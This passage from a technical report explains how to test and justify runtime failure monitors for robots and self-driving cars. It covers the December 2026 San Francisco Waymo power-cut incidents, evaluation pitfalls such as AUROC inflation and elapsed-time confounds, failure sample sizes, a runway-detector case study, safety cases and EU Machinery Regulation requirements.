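The effects on other people were serious. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing that also speaks for the city's fire, police and emergency departments, records these incidents:

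- A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire.
- Stationary cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

The city counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new trips did not immediately clear the streets. SFMTA warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. According to the two filings, Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the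 city had records of at least four.

At a later hearing before the city's Board of Supervisors, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to a summary from the county transport authority, SFCTA, the company and city officials agreed that they relied too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that California approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also require a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. Neither rule establishes what went wrong in December.

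Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again on the Fourth of July, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

A rule that compares p · H with C for one car at a time would not have accounted for much of the problem in December. A single car that pauses for 20 seconds disrupts other road users little, but each pause causes more disruption when hundreds of cars ask for help at once. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there need to ask less often. One decision then replaces many separate requests, but a mistake in it could affect every car in the region.

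## Testing the monitor and deciding whether to rely on it

Before relying on a monitor, a company has to find out how often it is right, because that affects whether the machine should stop, slow down or carry on after an alarm. The person deciding whether to accept the monitor usually sees a few summary figures from the developers. Even accurate figures can be a poor guide to how the monitor will perform in use, because they depend heavily on which runs the developers tested.

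*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) calls for an evaluation to establish that the machine never reaches a dangerous state, that it stays available for work, and that the monitor runs within the limits of the onboard computer. No finite test can prove that a delivery robot will never reach a dangerous state, so in practice testers estimate how often the monitor fails, and somebody decides whether that rate is acceptable.

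### The test runs

A useful test needs five sets of runs:

| Test set | Example for a delivery robot | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar successes | Ordinary trips along the usual pavement | False alarms in routine work |
| Familiar failures | Getting stuck on a kerb where robots have stuck before | Misses on known problems |
| Harmless novelty | A first trip down an alley that leads to a car park | False alarms when the robot adapts |
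| Dangerous novelty | A first trip down an alley that leads to steps | Misses on new problems |
| Runs before and after a policy update | The same streets with the old policy and the new one | Whether the update has upset the monitor |

Test scenes work best in matched pairs, one with harmless novelty and one with dangerous novelty. If the alley with the car park is sunny and the one with the steps is dark, a monitor could tell them apart by brightness and appear to recognise danger. Testers should keep the light and the walls similar, and check that the steps are in view when they expect an alarm.

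Testers also need to find out how each run would have ended, which is impossible if every alarm stops the robot. They can instead have the monitor only log its alarms while a person with a stop button follows the robot. Ferreira and colleagues note that the correct answer is often unavailable while a machine is working, so engineers have to record everything, label it afterwards and repeat this periodically.

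Old recordings are only partly useful after a policy update. Engineers can pass the old camera images through the new policy to get its activations, but the new policy might have steered differently and met different scenes, so they also need to record new runs.

The test runs must also differ enough from the training runs. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of any one runway together when they split their landing images into training and validation sets, because those images are so alike that a random split would have leaked information between the sets. A delivery company should likewise hold back whole streets, and perhaps whole robots, for testing.

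Developers should finalize the model and its threshold before they look at the test data. A developer who tries 20 thresholds on the test runs and reports the best one has in effect trained on those runs. Jadhav and colleagues designed SFF, their continually updated monitor, on one set of simulated tasks. They tuned a few settings on separate development data, locked them and then ran each test once. They also marked which comparisons they had planned before seeing any results.

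### How leaving out harmless novelty flatters a monitor

Suppose a monitor measures only difference from the normal data. It flags 5 of 100 familiar successes and 95 of 100 dangerous new runs, which looks excellent. Then the testers add 100 harmless new runs, and the monitor flags 95 of those too:

| Measure | Without harmless novelty | With harmless novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 95% | 95% |
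| False alarm rate, by run | 5% | 50% |
| Alarms that are correct | 95% | 49% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The AUROC falls because it averages over the two kinds of success. The monitor scores 0.98 (an assumed figure) against familiar successes and 0.5 against harmless novelty, which it cannot tell from danger. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.74. A developer can therefore raise the AUROC just by adding more familiar trips to the test.

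The mix of runs will be different again in use. The results are more useful if testers report each kind of run separately, so that an operator can weight them by the mix it expects on its own streets.

Some standard tests contain no harmless novelty. Ferreira and colleagues describe two common ways to test whether a monitor spots new kinds of object: researchers either combine two image collections that have no labels in common, or train a classifier on some of the labels in one collection and keep the rest for the test. In both cases, as in Guérin and colleagues' experiment, the classifier cannot be right about any of the new images, so a monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar gets a perfect score.

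The same thing could have happened with Agia and colleagues' box-closing robots. The monitor based on image features flagged everything, which was apparent only from the successful runs.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do failures score higher than successes? | AUROC, calculated within one task |
| How often will the monitor interrupt safe work? | False alarms per hour at the chosen threshold |
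| How many failures will get past it? | Miss rate at the same threshold, with late alarms counted as misses |
| Will there be time to act? | Share of failures with enough warning for the planned response |
| Will people be safer? | Harm in the same scenarios with and without the monitor |

AUROC is much more useful for rejecting a monitor than for accepting one. If it is close to 0.5 on the runs that matter, changing the threshold is unlikely to help much. Hodge and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work a low miss rate matters more than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow a machine down and make its operators distrust it.

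Pooling attempts from different tasks can inflate a monitor's AUROC. Suppose a robot arm fails in 40 of 100 attempts to fold a towel and in 5 of 100 attempts to move a cup. A monitor that scores every towel attempt 1 and every cup attempt 0 has an AUROC of 0.75, although its scores don't depend on how any attempt is going. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this by comparing failures only with successes on the same task.

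An average warning time can also be misleading. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to stop safely, and in ten failures the monitor gives warnings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 seconds. The median is three seconds, which is longer than the robot needs, but four of the ten warnings come too late. The monitor's computing time also shortens the warning, and the slowest case matters more than the typical one. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

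To measure a monitor's effect on harm, testers have to run it together with the response its alarm triggers. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulation exposed several safety violations that tests of the model alone had missed. They also describe driving experiments in which researchers ran the same simulated scenarios with and without a monitor, then counted the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

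Suppose a company runs 200 simulated scenarios twice, once without the monitor and once with it. Without the monitor there are 12 collisions. The monitor prevents nine of them but causes two new ones by stopping the robot in front of a forklift, so there are five collisions with it. Only the 11 scenarios where the outcome changed help show whether the monitor makes a difference. If it made none, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as good as nine to two would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the monitor helps, at least in the simulator.

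The company should also compare the monitor with one that stops the robot just as often but at random. Random stops also prevent some collisions, as the calculation for Haider and colleagues' robot arm showed, and they cost nothing to develop.

### When the clock seems to predict failure

Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, because a robot that cannot finish its task keeps trying until the time limit. This difference in length can make a useless monitoring score appear to detect failures perfectly.

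Suppose a robot arm moving a cup takes between 10 and 18 seconds when it succeeds, and every failed run lasts until the 30-second limit. Let the "anomaly score" be the number of seconds since the start. The peak score is then at most 18 for a successful run and 30 for a failed one, so the AUROC is 1.0 and a threshold of 19 separates the two groups without error. But ten seconds into a run, the score is 10 whether the arm is about to succeed or has already dropped the cup.

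Jadhav and colleagues found nearly this result in one of their simulated test suites. Elapsed time alone would have flagged every failure with a false alarm rate of 10.1%. They then measured each run's peak score only up to the length of the shortest recorded run of the same task, so every run had the same time to build up a score. With this change, the AUROC of elapsed time fell to 0.500.

A learned monitor can pick up the same clue indirectly. This can happen with running totals, like those of *SAFE* and STAC, and with a score based on activations, if the activations reflect how long the policy has been attempting the task. Even the maximum of a purely random score tends to be higher in a longer run, because the score has more chances to reach a high value.

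Cutting the runs short discards anything the monitor detects after the cut. If the shortest successful run took 10 seconds, a failure that begins at 15 seconds will not count. Testers should report results for both the cut and the full-length runs, and compare the monitor with a plain timer on the full-length runs. A timer that calls somebody after 19 seconds is fine, but a company should not pay for a neural network that does the same job.

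### How many failures are enough

If a monitor's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two failures out of two, the result in Stocco and Tonella's retraining experiment, m is 78%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, testers need 59 failures with none missed, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the monitor misses one or two, they need more:

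| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, none missed | Failures needed, one missed | Failures needed, two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to choose in advance how many failures to test the monitor on. If they start with 59, see one miss and carry on to 93, they have given the monitor two chances to pass, and the confidence is lower than 95%.

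The smallest test also often fails good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 59 failures only about 30% of the time. With 124 failures and two misses allowed, it would pass about 55% of the time. A company that expects a 2% miss rate and wants to show that the rate is below 5% should plan for an even larger test, or accept that it may reject a good enough monitor.

These numbers are valid only if the failures are independent. If a robot slips off the same wet kerb 59 times in one afternoon, the results show only how well the monitor handles that kerb. The miss rate must also be the same for every type of failure. If the 59 failures are 50 dropped parcels and nine collisions, and the monitor catches them all, its miss rate for collisions alone could still be as high as 28%.

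False alarms are easier to measure because safe operation is plentiful. If a monitor raises no false alarms in T hours, the true rate is below about 3/T per hour at 95% confidence, assuming the alarms occur independently. Showing that the rate is below one every ten hours therefore takes 30 hours without a false alarm. If there are five false alarms in 100 hours, the true rate could be as high as about 10.5 per 100 hours at the same confidence level.

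Waiting for real failures is rarely practical. If one trip in 1,000 fails, a fleet has to make about 59,000 trips to produce 59 failures, and by then it may be running a different policy. Engineers therefore have to stage or simulate most failures, and these may be easier to detect than natural ones. The calculated miss rate also applies only to failures like those in the test, not to kinds of danger that nobody thought to include.

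### A landing system with three monitors

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and scored them in the same way. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range the system's designers had specified. The second measured the brightness, saturation, detail and edges of each image, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training images. The third recorded the ranges of the runway detector's internal numbers on correct detections, and rejected anything outside them.

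The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had never seen. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. Their published figures give these results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Detector's internal numbers | 11% | 20% | 38% |
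| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because the three together caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. But the last column shows that the monitors of position and image properties barely did better than rejecting images at random, which would be correct 20% of the time. Together, the three monitors rejected safe images that made up 31% of the test set. The detector was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor.

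The position check may still be worth having, since the designers never promised that the detector would work outside the specified range. The test was also strict, counting a detection as an error unless the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least 70% of the area they covered together. Some of the errors may therefore have been boxes that were only slightly inaccurate. An aircraft takes many images on one approach and could perhaps do without some of them, but the study treated each image separately.

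The researchers then altered the images and tested the two monitors that do not rely on position. In the thickest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the image-property monitor rejected 94% of those. With random noise, that monitor rejected practically every image at every noise level. At the mildest level, about two-thirds of its rejections were wrong. At the strongest, the detector failed on 82% of images, so most of the monitor's rejections were correct, and a test using only heavy noise would have made it look very good.

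Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in conditions as rare as these, but they conclude that the monitors reject too many safe cases on ordinary images for safety-critical use.

### What a safety case has to contain

Test results justify relying on a monitor only as part of a wider argument. In many industries this is a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York reviewed how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could support a safety case.

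Engineers start from the harm the whole system could cause and work down to the monitor. For a warehouse robot, the requirement might be that it must not hit anyone at more than walking pace. Engineers would work out from this how early the monitor must raise an alarm, how many failures it may miss and how many false alarms the warehouse can tolerate. The monitor's requirements should be measurable, and testers independent of the developers should check the learned model before anyone deploys it.

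A safety case needs separate evidence about the training data. Hodge and colleagues ask that the data cover the intended conditions, exclude irrelevant cases, be accurate and be suitably balanced. A safety case could fail on this evidence before anyone tests the monitor, as might have happened with the landing images if nobody had compared them with the specification.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a robot that has learnt to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work just as well under black ceilings, but a network may become very uncertain there. A monitor that supports a safety case should ideally ignore the ceiling and react to unfamiliar things that affect the task.

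The argument has to remain valid after deployment, so engineers should log any breach of a requirement, decide in advance how to respond to alerts, and revise the safety case when they retrain the policy or the monitor. This is manageable with two releases a year but much harder for a fleet like Wang and colleagues', which received a new policy every 50 training steps. The review gives no worked example for such a fleet.

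There is also no established way to estimate the whole machine's risk from a monitor's error rate. Hodge and colleagues report that safety cases tend to use general patterns of argument that do not capture how the learned component affects the system. Ferreira and colleagues call the effect of perception errors on overall safety an unsolved problem. For now, paired runs with and without the monitor are probably the most direct evidence available.

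### The EU Machinery Regulation

Companies that sell robots in the European Union will also have to comply with the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230). It replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). It covers machines such as warehouse robots, while cars have their own approval rules.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of higher-risk product for which the regulation requires assessment by an outside body. One category is safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". Another is machinery with such systems built in.

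A monitor that stops a robot before it hits somebody performs a safety function. If the monitor also refits itself after every episode, as SFF does, it closely matches the description of self-evolving behaviour. The wording is less clear about a frozen monitor, which learnt from data but stopped changing before it was sold. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with an assessor early.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how a self-evolving machine will behave after it goes on the market. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European farm machinery association, this applies particularly to where the machine will move and what tasks it will perform. If a manufacturer assessed a robot only in warehouse aisles, and the robot then learnt to cross the loading bay, the assessment would no longer cover everything the robot does. The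 manufacturer must also ensure that the machine stores data each time safety software makes a decision. These records would help testers check alarms against what happened next.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July, removing most of the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains in its note *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that this makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

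The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for such systems, including those on quality management and on monitoring products after sale. The amendment does not change the Machinery Regulation's start date of 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may therefore need outside assessments for up to a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

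### Checking an adaptation before the robot uses it

An outside assessment before sale cannot examine everything a robot will learn later. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, aims to move some of the checking into the robot's own software. Larsen, Ali and colleagues, in *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, set out its four aims:

- enable robots to adapt to changes in their structure or surroundings that nobody foresaw;
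- provide evidence of safety before, during and after an adaptation;
- improve deep learning so that it reduces uncertainty as the robot adapts;
- make systems that combine deep learning with conventional software trustworthy.

Many self-adapting systems use a loop in which software monitors the machine, analyses a change, plans a response and carries it out, drawing on stored knowledge throughout. RoboSAPIENS adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and action. For example, a robot taking apart old laptops may meet a screw that will not turn. It works out the likely cause and plans to change tools or press harder. Before acting, it tests the plan in simulation and checks that it meets the safety and performance requirements.

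A separate "trustworthiness checker" sits between the adaptation software and the robot, in case the simulation relied on a false assumption. It also checks experiments that the robot performs to learn more. For example, a ship might need to zigzag to collect data on how its handling has changed, and the checker should allow this only when there is enough clear water around the ship.

This arrangement would give a monitor some of the evidence that normal data lack. An anomaly would start an investigation, and the checker would assess the new behaviour before the robot used it. The check is only as good as its requirements and simulator, though. A failed sensor could also give both the robot and the checker wrong data. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and put "guarantee" in quotation marks. Their paper describes the project's plans, including trials with disassembly robots, warehouse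 robots, a ship and robots that work with people, so it does not yet show that the method works.

The paper also argues that the older machinery directive was too strict because it prevented the legal use of any robot with a learned element in its control system. The new regulation allows these robots to be approved through outside assessment, which makes the quality of the evidence more important.

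### Evidence to demand after each policy update

An update can change the failures, the false alarms and the numbers that the monitor reads, so earlier test results do not automatically carry over. Before accepting the combination of new policy and monitor, a company should ask for:

1. The exact versions of the policy, monitor and threshold that the testers used, with confirmation that the same versions will go into the machines.
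2. False alarms per hour with the new policy, reported separately for familiar work and for each new skill.
3. Results on matched pairs of harmless and dangerous novelty, including cases chosen by somebody other than the developers.
4. Enough independent failures under the new policy to support the claimed miss rate. For a limit of 5%, that means 59 with none missed, with a separate count for each serious kind of harm.
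5. A replay of archived failures and near misses, with an explanation for any that the previous monitor caught and this one misses.
6. A comparison with a plain timer and with random alarms at the same rate, along with AUROCs for runs cut to equal length.
7. The share of failures with enough warning for the planned response, using the slowest computing time measured on the machine's own hardware.
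8. Paired runs with and without the monitor, counting any harm that its interventions cause.
9. A record of everything the developers changed after they first saw the test results. If they changed the model or the threshold, they need new test runs.
10. A revised safety case that names the conditions under which the company will withdraw the monitor, and a tested way to restore the previous policy and monitor together.
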